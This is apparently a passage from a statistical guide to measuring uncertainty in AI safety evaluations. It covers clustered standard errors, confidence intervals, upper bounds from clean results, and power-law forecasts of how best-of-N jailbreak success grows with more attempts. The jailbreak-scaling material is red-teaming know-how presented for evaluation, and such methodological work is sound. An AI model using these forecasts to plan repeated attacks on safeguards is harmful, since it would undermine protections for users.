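GPT-5.5's five responses all agreed on 92.5% of the 1,200 prompts. These counts imply a ρ of about 0.93 and a design effect of about 4.7, so the 6,000 responses had an effective sample size of about 1,270. The four extra responses per prompt added the equivalent of only about 70 more prompts.

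But responses can agree often even when ρ is low. DeepSeek V4 Pro never refused 98.4% of the prompts and refused the other 1.6% exactly once in five responses. Its responses agreed even more often than GPT-5.5's, yet its ρ was close to zero. Because no prompt was refused twice, the refusals look like rare chance events spread over the prompts, and repeated responses were nearly as useful as new prompts for estimating the refusal rate. A safety evaluator who sees mostly refusals should check whether the few non-refusals fall on the same prompts before assuming that repetition is useless.

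Readers often can't make this check from a published result. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in 4 of 328 cases. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, but each of the 4 cases is a prompt. That result gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail. The average rate of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts had one, to 1.2%, if each had five. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found none that reported how strongly responses to the same prompt agreed.

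### The limits of resampling

Drawing more responses per prompt raises the effective sample size only up to a ceiling. As n grows, the effective sample size for each prompt approaches 1/ρ independent responses. For Model A, this ceiling is about 1.6 per prompt, or 165 for all 100 prompts, and ten responses per prompt already give 154. For Model B, it is about 26 per prompt, or 2,600 in total.

The expected standard errors, in percentage points, show what each model gains from more responses and from more prompts:

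| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For Model A, sampling ten times as many responses to the same prompts reduces the standard error by only a fifth, while using ten times as many prompts reduces it by more than two thirds. For Model B, repeating the prompts works nearly as well as adding new ones, at least up to ten responses per prompt.

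Miller recommends drawing enough responses per prompt that the within-prompt variance divided by n is much smaller than the between-prompt variance, since further responses then have little effect. If θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the true-or-false test described earlier, two responses per question cut the variance of the average by a third compared with one response. Four cut it by half and six by five ninths, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds. By Miller's rule, ten responses per prompt are plenty for Model A but too few for Model B, where the within-prompt variance divided by 10 is still more than twice the between-prompt variance.

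Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repetition can narrow confidence intervals on a programming benchmark. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode problems, with two prompt templates, and an automatic judge tested every program. On average, a model's five attempts all passed or all failed on about 80% of problems. In the main analysis, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than about 23%.

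The ceiling would probably be higher in an evaluation where θ is more often in the middle of its range. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and caution that higher temperatures could make repetition more valuable. Safety evaluators shouldn't assume their own ρ will be similar.

The same limit applies when a judge rates the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings from one model on the VerifyBench test were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

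### Dividing a budget between prompts and responses

If new prompts cost nothing and the evaluator can afford a fixed number of responses, the most precise design for the wider population uses one response per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this rule for a related statistic, and the argument carries over to the average rate. With T responses in total, M equals T/n, so the variance is:

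variance of the average rate = (n × between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance) / T

Raising n can only increase this, unless all prompts have the same θ.

But new prompts do cost something. Someone has to write a harmful request, check that it is really harmful and make sure it doesn't duplicate another. Zhou and colleagues include this cost in a formula for the best number of responses per prompt:

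best n = √(within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance × cost of a prompt / cost of a response)

Suppose a new prompt costs as much as ten responses. The formula gives about 2.5 responses per prompt for Model A and 16 for Model B. The next table compares designs that each cost about as much as 2,000 responses.

| Design | Standard error, Model A | Standard error, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 181 prompts, 1 response each | 2.24 points | 2.23 points |
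| 153 prompts, 3 responses each | 2.09 points | 1.45 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 responses each | 2.42 points | 1.10 points |
| 76 prompts, 16 responses each | 2.74 points | 1.08 points |

The standard error increases only slightly when n is moderately far from its best value. With ten responses per prompt, it is about 16% above its minimum for Model A and only 2% above for Model B. An evaluator who must use one design for both models could reasonably choose the 100 prompts with ten responses each.

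The evaluator doesn't know the variance between prompts or the variance among responses to the same prompt in advance, and one response per prompt can't separate them. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot run with two or three responses per prompt. On their benchmark, repetition improved precision only slightly, and its main benefit was letting them estimate the two variances. Safety evaluators may need more responses per prompt simply because they report pass@k.

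Part of the budget could also go to different wordings of the same request. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared the options on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to use all the available questions before adding new wordings. After using every question, an evaluator who had only one wording and one response per question couldn't reduce the error further.

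Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, use disagreements between repeated runs to decide how narrow an interval can safely be. They spread a fixed budget over different tasks and repeat only some of them. If the repeats vary little, the interval is narrower at the same confidence level. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

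### Fixed prompts or a wider population

All the standard errors for Model A in the tables above concern a wider population of prompts. If the claim is only about the model's rate on these 100 prompts, the between-prompt variance drops out, because repeating the evaluation wouldn't change the prompts:

fixed-prompt variance = within-prompt variance / (M × n)

This gives a standard error of 0.60 points for Model A and 0.93 for Model B. The fixed-prompt intervals are 8.8% to 11.2% for A and 8.2% to 11.8% for B.

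Model A's pooled standard error of 0.95 points is therefore wrong for both targets. It is too small for the wider population, where the correct figure is 2.42, and too large for the fixed prompts. The pooled calculation treats each response as if it came from a freshly chosen prompt, so the number of responses to weak prompts could vary by chance, but every prompt actually gets exactly ten responses. For the fixed prompts, Model A's 1,000 responses give the same precision as about 2,500 independent ones, so the effective sample size depends on the target as well as on the data.

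Zhou and colleagues found the same two errors in their programming results. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set. For each of three models, they then simulated 1,000 data sets resembling the model's results. Pooled 95% intervals contained the true rate for the wider population of problems in only 60% to 72% of simulations, but contained the rate for the fixed problems in at least 99.6%. Fixed-benchmark intervals contained the rate for the fixed problems in 91% to 95% of simulations and the rate for the wider population in only 12% to 48%.

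Evaluators often report the fixed-prompt uncertainty without labeling it as such. They run the whole benchmark several times and report how much the total score varies between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this measures only the randomness in the model's answers, because every run uses the same questions. In ten runs over Model A's 100 prompts, the score would typically vary by about 1.9 points, and dividing by √10 gives the fixed-prompt standard error of 0.60.

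#### Which target is right

Researchers disagree about whether an evaluation should measure performance on its fixed set of questions or on the larger population they represent. Wang argues that the fixed set is rarely the right target, because most evaluations use their questions to measure an underlying ability. The exceptions are evaluations where the specific questions matter, such as a driving test with a published list of questions. Miller also treats the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population.

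Other researchers target the fixed set of prompts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) aims to estimate a model's average on one benchmark, so it keeps every task and varies only the number of responses. This target also avoids the assumption that prompts are a random sample from a wider population, which they seldom are. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent LeetCode problems available, and they concede that treating these as a random sample is an idealization. This assumption is even less realistic for harmful prompts, which red-teamers often write or select because they expect them to work.

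A fixed-prompt interval is appropriate when a developer has patched 100 known jailbreaks and wants to know whether those 100 still work. But a claim that a model complies with 10% of harmful requests is about requests that aren't in the test. That claim needs the wider interval, and even the wider interval probably understates the uncertainty because the test prompts weren't randomly sampled.

Even a correct interval for a wider population covers only prompts like those in the test, because a standard error calculated from the test prompts cannot account for how they differ from real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, not attacks, so the benchmarks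 could still resemble what attackers send.

In a middle case, the evaluator draws M prompts at random from a finite list of L prompts and wants the rate for the whole list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for a similar design, in which the between-prompt part is multiplied by 1 − M/L. If Model A's 100 prompts were a random quarter of a list of 400, the standard error would be about 2.1 points. The factor is zero when the whole list is tested, which leaves only the fixed-prompt variance, and it approaches one as the list grows, which gives the formula for the wider population.

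For a fixed prompt set, the evaluator gains most from repeating prompts with mixed results, because prompts that always succeed or always fail add no variance. If Model A's observed shares were exact, moving nearly all 1,000 responses to its 20 weak prompts would cut the fixed-prompt standard error from 0.57 points to about 0.25. But the evaluator has to find those prompts first, and ten responses may not reveal a weak one. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* cites earlier research in which plans based on a small pilot were less efficient than giving every unit the same number of observations.

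### NIST's mixed models

In the NIST report AI 800-3, published in February 2026, Keller and colleagues call the two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". NIST lets evaluators choose between them but wants them to state in every report which one they are estimating.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge). They compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models. A mixed model of this kind expresses the log-odds of a correct answer, log(θ / (1 − θ)), as the sum of a term for the language model's ability and a term for the question's difficulty. Like the hierarchical models described earlier, it treats the difficulties as draws from a shared distribution.

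On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracies but different intervals. The interval from the simple average was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it included variation from the choice of questions. Averaging several trials per question narrowed the interval for generalized accuracy, and the mixed model narrowed it further.

The mixed model gains this precision by making more assumptions, and the gain is real only if they fit the data. NIST notes that the method provides some ways to check them. Checking would matter for a safety evaluation like Model A's, because mixed models usually assume that prompt difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, but Model A's observed shares are all 0%, 20% or 80%. NIST's study covered tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it doesn't show how well the method handles results this uneven.

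Mixed models also separate the two kinds of variance for each part of a benchmark. A group of language models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. Model A differs from Model B in the same way.

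### Choosing the level at which to cluster

The calculations for Models A and B assume that the 100 prompts are independent draws. In many safety benchmarks they aren't, because the writers often produce prompts from a few templates or reword the same request, so a model that fails on one version is likely to fail on others. Kaur shows that even weak correlation matters when the groups are large. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

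Suppose Model A's 100 prompts were 20 harmful requests, each in five templates, and that the ten prompts with an 80% success rate came from two requests and the ten with a 20% rate from two others. The evaluator should calculate one rate for each request and use the standard deviation of those 20 rates to calculate the standard error. The standard error rises from 2.4 to 5.5 points, and the effective sample size of the 1,000 responses falls to about 30. Twenty requests are also too few for the usual confidence interval to be reliable.

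The right level for clustering depends on how the evaluator chose the prompts, specifically on whether they sampled whole groups. Didenko and colleagues cite research by the economist Alberto Abadie and others showing that correlation within a group is not by itself a reason to cluster. An evaluator who picks requests and then writes five versions of each has sampled requests, and should cluster by request. This also accounts for agreement between responses to the same prompt, because those responses all belong to the same request.

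Results within a topic can be similar, as they were for Larsen's prompts about copyrighted material. But if an evaluator deliberately covers a fixed list of topics and draws prompts independently within each, the topics are not a random sample, so the evaluator needs to cluster by topic only for claims that extend beyond the list.

The choice is harder when an evaluator applies the same templates to every request, as Kanke did in *DeflectBench*. Kanke calculated intervals by resampling the 80 claims while keeping the 15 templates fixed. GPT-5.5's overall refusal rate was 52.8%, with an interval of 52.3% to 53.3%. The interval is narrow because refusal hardly depended on the claim. It depended heavily on the template, with GPT-5.5 refusing every request in some templates that mentioned a political campaign and none in those that asked for examples to teach students about manipulation.

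Kanke's interval is therefore reasonable for new claims in the same 15 templates, but it provides almost no information about new templates. If the 15 templates were a random sample, the standard deviation of their refusal rates would give a standard error of about 13 points, and the interval would run from roughly 28% to 78%. Even that interval is only a rough guide, because Kanke chose the templates to contrast different framings.

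With so few templates, an evaluator can report the rate for each one and state that the overall interval applies only to the templates tested. To generalize to new templates, the evaluator needs to test many more templates and use a method that accounts for variation among both requests and templates, such as a mixed model with a term for each.

Testing several models on the same prompts makes the estimated difference between their rates more precise, so applying this correction to a comparison would adjust the uncertainty in the wrong direction.

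An attack that adapts to the model's responses counts as one independent unit, however many messages it contains. According to Kaur, a second trial needs a different attacker or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

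## Intervals for few prompts and rare successes

After accounting for clustering, an evaluator still has to turn the standard error into an interval. The usual choice is the normal interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that estimates from repeated evaluations would follow a bell curve and that the calculated standard error is close to the true one. Both assumptions can fail when there are few prompts, when the rate is near 0% or 100%, or when a handful of prompts produce nearly all the successes.

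### Coverage

Coverage is the share of repeated studies whose interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have a coverage of 95%.

Suppose a model's true any-success rate is 5% and an evaluator tests 30 prompts. In 21% of repeated studies, no prompt succeeds, and the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. The normal interval contains the true rate in only 78% of studies, compared with 94% for the Wilson interval.

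Drawing more responses per prompt doesn't solve the problem when successes are concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose 2% of prompts (the weak ones) always succeed and the rest never do. An evaluator who draws ten responses to each of 100 prompts has 1,000 responses, but there is a 13% chance that the sample includes no weak prompts. Even with a clustered standard error, the normal interval covers the true rate only about 87% of the time. Coverage would be no better with 1,000 prompts if only 0.2% of them were weak. In both cases the evaluator can expect to find just two weak prompts, and coverage depends more on that number than on the number of prompts or responses. When the interval misses the true rate, it is usually too low, which makes the model look safer than it is.

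### When the normal interval is good enough

Miller justifies the normal interval with the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, however the individual scores are distributed. The theorem applies when the scores have finite variance, as successes and failures always do, and the number of questions is large. Most of Miller's examples have thousands of questions.

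Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, and simulated 200 data sets per rate at each size. Normal intervals covered the true rate too rarely at the small sizes, and with 100 questions the 95% interval still covered it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to the intended coverage even with few questions. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some normal intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

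The 92.5% coverage, though close to 95%, is an average over all possible success rates. Safety evaluations often have rates near zero, where the normal interval does worse, as the 87% in the example above shows.

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found a more extreme case in tests of agents that operate phone apps. They based their simulation on real results, in which about 68% of task configurations never succeeded and about 32% always did. With three runs per configuration, the normal interval contained a configuration's true success rate 25% of the time, mainly because three identical results give a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time.

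Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works with thousands of questions. They argue that evaluators should use the alternatives anyway, because these are just as easy to calculate, perform no worse on large samples and don't require anyone to decide how many questions are enough. The argument is persuasive when each prompt has a single yes-or-no result, but the alternatives take more work when each prompt's result is an average over several responses.

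### Small samples of clustered results

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups, such as several questions about the same passage. Each group had its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution around the model's overall rate. Repeated sampling has the same structure, with each prompt's responses forming a group.

In small samples, neither the ordinary normal interval nor the one with Miller's clustered standard error had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian version of the Beta-binomial model, one of the hierarchical models described earlier, had the right coverage at every sample size. The test favored this model somewhat because the simulated group probabilities always came from a Beta distribution, which may not fit real prompts. For example, the Beta distribution fitted to Model A has a mean of about 8%, but the observed average rate is 10%.

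Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. Anglin tests one in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, which replaces the number of results in the Wilson formula with an adjusted effective sample size:

adjusted effective sample size = effective sample size × (1.96 / t)²

Here t is the value that replaces 1.96 when an evaluator estimates the standard error from few clusters. It comes from Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. With 100 prompts, t is 1.98 and the adjustment hardly matters. With 20 prompts, t is 2.09 and the effective sample size falls by 12%.

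For Model A's average rate, the adjustment reduces the effective sample size from 154 to 150. The Wilson interval is 6.2% to 15.8%, and the normal interval is 5.3% to 14.7%. For Model B, the Wilson interval is 8.0% to 12.4%, and the normal interval is 7.8% to 12.2%. With this many weak prompts, the choice of formula matters much less than the correction for clustering.

Anglin's simulations grouped texts by the person who wrote them instead of grouping responses by prompt. A classifier was right 90% of the time on average, and the intra-cluster correlation was about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the Agresti–Coull interval, a close relative of the Wilson interval, had 93.0% coverage with the effective sample size alone and 94.7% with the adjustment. The simulations didn't include correlations as high as Model A's 0.61.

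### Choosing an interval

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, is another option for yes-or-no results. Its upper end is the rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. Its lower end is the rate at which a count at or above the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. If the prompts are independent, the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

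This guarantee makes the exact interval somewhat wider. For Model A's any-success rate, the exact interval is 12.7% to 29.2% and the Wilson interval is 13.3% to 28.9%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. The exact interval is the better choice when an evaluator has to guarantee coverage, since the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below 95% at particular rates.

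Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small yes-or-no data sets with true rates from 2% to 98%. Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time in the worst case.

The next table lists the data that each method suits.

| Method | Suitable data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval with clustered standard error | Average rate or pass@k, with hundreds of prompts and many that succeed | Too narrow when few prompts succeed |
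| Wilson | One yes-or-no result per independent prompt, such as the any-success rate | Ignores clustering unless the evaluator adjusts the sample size |
| Exact binomial | The same data, especially with no successes | Usually wider than necessary |
| Beta-binomial | Average rate from several responses per prompt, with few prompts or rare successes | Depends on the assumed distribution of θ |
| Prompt-level bootstrap | Statistics without a simple formula, with 100 or more prompts | Too narrow with few prompts, and useless with no successes |

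Wilson intervals calculated from individual responses handle rates near zero well but still treat the responses as independent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models reason in games, reports intervals calculated both with Wilson and with a method that accounts for clustering. The clustered intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals for the four individual models, and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled results.

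### Resampling prompts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the observed data as a stand-in for the population and drawing new samples from it. The prompt-level version, also called the cluster bootstrap, has four steps:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten responses to each prompt drawn, and recalculate the statistic.
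3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For Model A's average rate, this gives an interval of about 5.6% to 15.0%. The method's main advantage is that the same steps work for almost any statistic, such as the median θ̂ (the observed share of successes) within a topic or the ratio of two models' rates.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or statistic is complicated. It can also be inaccurate for simple rates in small samples. In Arawjo's simulations, ordinary bootstrap intervals for yes-or-no data contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% of the time with 100. Arawjo strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 items.

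The uncertainty an interval reflects depends on what the evaluator resamples. D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which tasks differed in difficulty and each task had several configurations. When they resampled only the runs, the intervals contained the average success rate 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this coverage to 56%, and also resampling tasks raised it to 95%. Resampling only the runs keeps the tasks and configurations fixed, so it produces the equivalent of a fixed-prompt interval.

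This isn't always clear from published error bars. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's label "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", from which readers can't tell whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval. Many labs plot one standard error on each side of the estimate, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. For Model A, such bars would run from 7.6% to 12.4%.

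### Why resampling responses distorts the any-success rate

D'Oro and colleagues used a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the runs as well as the tasks. This does limited harm when estimating an average rate. Resampling the responses to a prompt doesn't change its expected share of successes, but it counts the randomness in the responses twice, because the observed shares already include it. For Model B, this raises the standard error from 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points.

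This extra width can be useful in small samples. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, Anglin's cluster bootstrap had 91.7% coverage and the hierarchical version had 94.7%, after a correction for rates near 0% or 100%. With only three texts per person, the hierarchical intervals were too wide.

For the any-success rate, resampling responses causes a more serious error. If a prompt has 1 success in 10 responses, each of the ten new draws has a 90% chance of missing it. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the prompt still counts as a success in only 65% of resamples. A prompt with no successes can never gain one. The errors therefore all go in the same direction, and they are largest for prompts that succeeded only once:

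| Successes in 10 | Share of resamples with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 8 | over 99.9% |

Model A's any-success rate falls from 20% to an average of 19% in the resamples, and Model B's falls from 60% to 45%. Model B's 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%, which excludes the observed 60%. Resampling only the prompts gives an interval of 50% to 69%, the same as the Wilson interval to the nearest percentage point.

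An evaluator should therefore calculate the any-success result for each prompt first, then resample the prompts. The same applies to pass@k, since resampling responses would again lose some rare successes.

### No successes in 1,000 responses

Suppose a third model gives no harmful response in ten tries at each of the same 100 prompts. Its average rate is 0%, its clustered standard error is zero, and every bootstrap resample is all zeros. The adjusted Wilson interval doesn't work either, because its effective sample size is zero divided by zero.

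Anglin corrects the bootstrap by adding an artificial cluster with one success and one failure before resampling. This would give the interval some width, but if there were no real successes, the artificial success alone would determine its upper end.

A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a result this clean became implausible. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. If all N results are independent, the bound p solves:

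(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/N, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With 1,000 independent responses, the bound is 0.3%. If responses to the same prompt always agree, the evaluator effectively has only 100 results, and the bound is 3%.

The evaluator cannot tell from the data which bound is right. 1,000 safe responses would occur about 5% of the time if every prompt had θ = 0.3%, and also if 3% of prompts always succeeded and the rest never did. The intra-cluster correlation is very different in these two cases, but the evaluator needs some successes to estimate it, because the estimate depends on whether they fall on the same prompts.

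An evaluator can still assume a correlation and calculate the bound with a Beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for clustered results. The table uses the correlations of Models A and B as examples.

| Assumed correlation | Upper bound on the average rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.30% |
| 0.04 (as in Model B) | 0.35% |
| 0.61 (as in Model A) | 1.3% |
| 1 (responses always agree) | 3.0% |

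Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula. For Model A, whose effective sample size is 154, this would give 1.9% instead of 1.3%. The assumed correlation could come from an earlier version of the model that had successes, but a new round of safety training may have changed the correlation.

The 3% bound holds without any such assumption. The chance that a prompt gives ten safe responses is (1 − θ)¹⁰, which is never more than 1 − θ, the chance that it gives one. For a given average rate, a result with no successes is therefore most likely when a prompt's responses always agree, and any weaker agreement gives an upper bound below 3%. Since none of the 100 prompts succeeded, 3% is also the upper bound on the any-success rate for ten responses.

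For a claim about only these 100 prompts, the bound on the average rate is 0.3% no matter how θ varies among them, because only the responses vary by chance.

A low average does not rule out a dangerous prompt. If a prompt picked in advance gives ten safe responses, the upper bound on its θ is still 26%, because a prompt with θ = 26% would give ten safe responses about 5% of the time.

With three responses per prompt, the bound on θ is 63%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* found no failures in three responses for 81.7% of its prompt-model pairs. It notes that prompts that fail only occasionally look the same as robust ones when sampled so few times.

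All these bounds for the wider population also assume that the prompts are independent. If the 100 prompts were 20 requests in five templates each, and a model that failed on one version of a request always failed on the others, the bound would be 14%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) got different bounds depending on the unit it counted. When its evaluation procedure raised no false alarms, the upper bound was 13.9% counting 20 separate components and 5.4% counting 54 finer units. The paper used the higher figure for its safety claim.

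These are one-sided bounds, suitable when the only question is how high the rate could be. The two-sided exact interval for 0 successes on 100 prompts has an upper limit of 3.6% instead of 3.0%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at that end.

### What a clean result can certify

Kaur calculates an upper bound on the success rate when no trial succeeds, assuming that the trials are approximately independent. The bound is 0.57% for 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and 0.14% for 2,100 prompts.

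How low such a bound needs to be depends on the harm. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass a 520-prompt test with no successes only 0.5% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 59% of the time. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. Seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed have at least 299 prompts, and none has 2,995.

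Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose the rate is either 1%, which is elevated, or 0.5%, which is acceptable. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, so it multiplies the odds in favor of that rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3, because a clean result is likely under both.

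Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the largest such change that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. Suppose the elevated rate is below about 0.0014% and the acceptable rate is half that. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, even a result with no failures cannot double the odds in favor of the acceptable rate. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

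Kaur does not conclude that clean results are worthless. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts changes the odds more than a single success does. A single success would also favor the lower rate, because the expected number of successes is about five at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. When the elevated rate is below about 0.13%, a single success changes the odds more than a clean result, and it favors the elevated rate.

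The independence assumption matters a great deal when an evaluator samples each prompt repeatedly. The third model's 1,000 safe responses raise the odds that its average rate is 0.5% rather than 1% about 150-fold if the responses are independent, but only 1.7-fold if responses to the same prompt always agree.

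## Predicting success over many attempts from a small sample

Attackers can automate thousands of attempts on one request, but evaluators often draw only 10 or 100 responses per prompt. The unbiased estimator of pass@k works only when k is no larger than n, the number of responses drawn per prompt. To estimate the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts from these smaller samples, an evaluator has to extrapolate, and the result depends on what they assume about prompts with no successes so far.

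### Why the average rate isn't enough

Each row of this table describes a population of prompts with an average rate of 10%. The populations differ only in how θ varies from prompt to prompt.

| Distribution of θ | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 26% | 41% | 53% |
| Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 10% | 45% | 80% | 93% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
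| 10% for every prompt | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Under Beta(0.1, 0.9), about half of the prompts have θ below 0.1%, compared with fewer than 1% under Beta(1, 9). These prompts hardly affect the average rate, but they largely determine how many prompts still have no success after 1,000 attempts.

Ten responses are rarely enough to distinguish these prompts from perfectly safe ones. A prompt with θ = 0.1% gives ten safe responses in a row 99% of the time, but has a 63% chance of at least one success within 1,000 attempts.

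### The first forecasts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, varying the text at random each time. They found that the success rate roughly followed a power law:

−log(pass@k) = a × k^(−b)

Under this law, every tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41.2% within 100 attempts and 62.7% within 1,000, so the left side fell from 0.887 to 0.467, a factor of 1.9. Dividing by 1.9 again gives a forecast of 78.2% for 10,000 attempts, and the measured rate was 78.0%.

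Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the whole curve up to 1,000 attempts instead of to two points. Their forecasts for 10,000 attempts had an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text attacks. The forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final rates, partly because the resampling procedure treated θ as zero for requests without a success.

They tried giving those unsuccessful requests small random probabilities, between the lowest value they had estimated for any other request and about a thirtieth of it. This reduced the error for text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 points to 0.9, but it made the forecasts for image attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 32 and 26 points too high, respectively.

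The power law was also puzzling because, for a single prompt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − θ)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that averaging over prompts slows the decline. Prompts with a high θ succeed early, so those without a success after k attempts mostly have a θ of around 1/k or less. The average chance that all k attempts fail therefore falls only as fast as the share of prompts with such a low θ shrinks as k grows.

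Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b arises only if the density of θ near zero is proportional to θᵇ⁻¹. Llama 3 8B was an exception, as the attack's success rate rose faster than a power law. This fits the explanation because the attack succeeded on every prompt within the available attempts, so there was no group of extremely resistant prompts.

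### From a fitted Beta distribution to a forecast

A Beta distribution has the required shape because its density near zero is proportional to θᵅ⁻¹. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in a forecasting method called SABER.

Suppose that θ follows Beta(α, β) across prompts. The chance that the first attempt on a random prompt fails is β/(α + β). By the updating rule for Beta distributions, a failure adds 1 to β, so the chance that the next attempt also fails is (β + 1)/(α + β + 1). Multiplying these chances gives the unbroken share, which is the share of prompts without a success after k attempts, or 1 − pass@k:

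unbroken share = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For Beta(1, 9), the product simplifies to 9/(9 + k). After 100 attempts it is 9/109, or 8.3%, which gives the 92% success rate in the table above.

When k is large, each new factor is close to 1 − α/k, and the product becomes approximately proportional to k^(−α):

pass@k ≈ 1 − C × k^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The exponent α controls how fast the risk grows. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share to about 79% of its earlier value if α is 0.1, and to about 32% if α is 0.5. When pass@k is close to 100%, −log(pass@k) almost equals the unbroken share, so Feng and colleagues' law agrees with the earlier power law, with b equal to α.

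The version of the method that they found most accurate in most cases has three steps:

1. Draw n responses to each prompt and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most probable.
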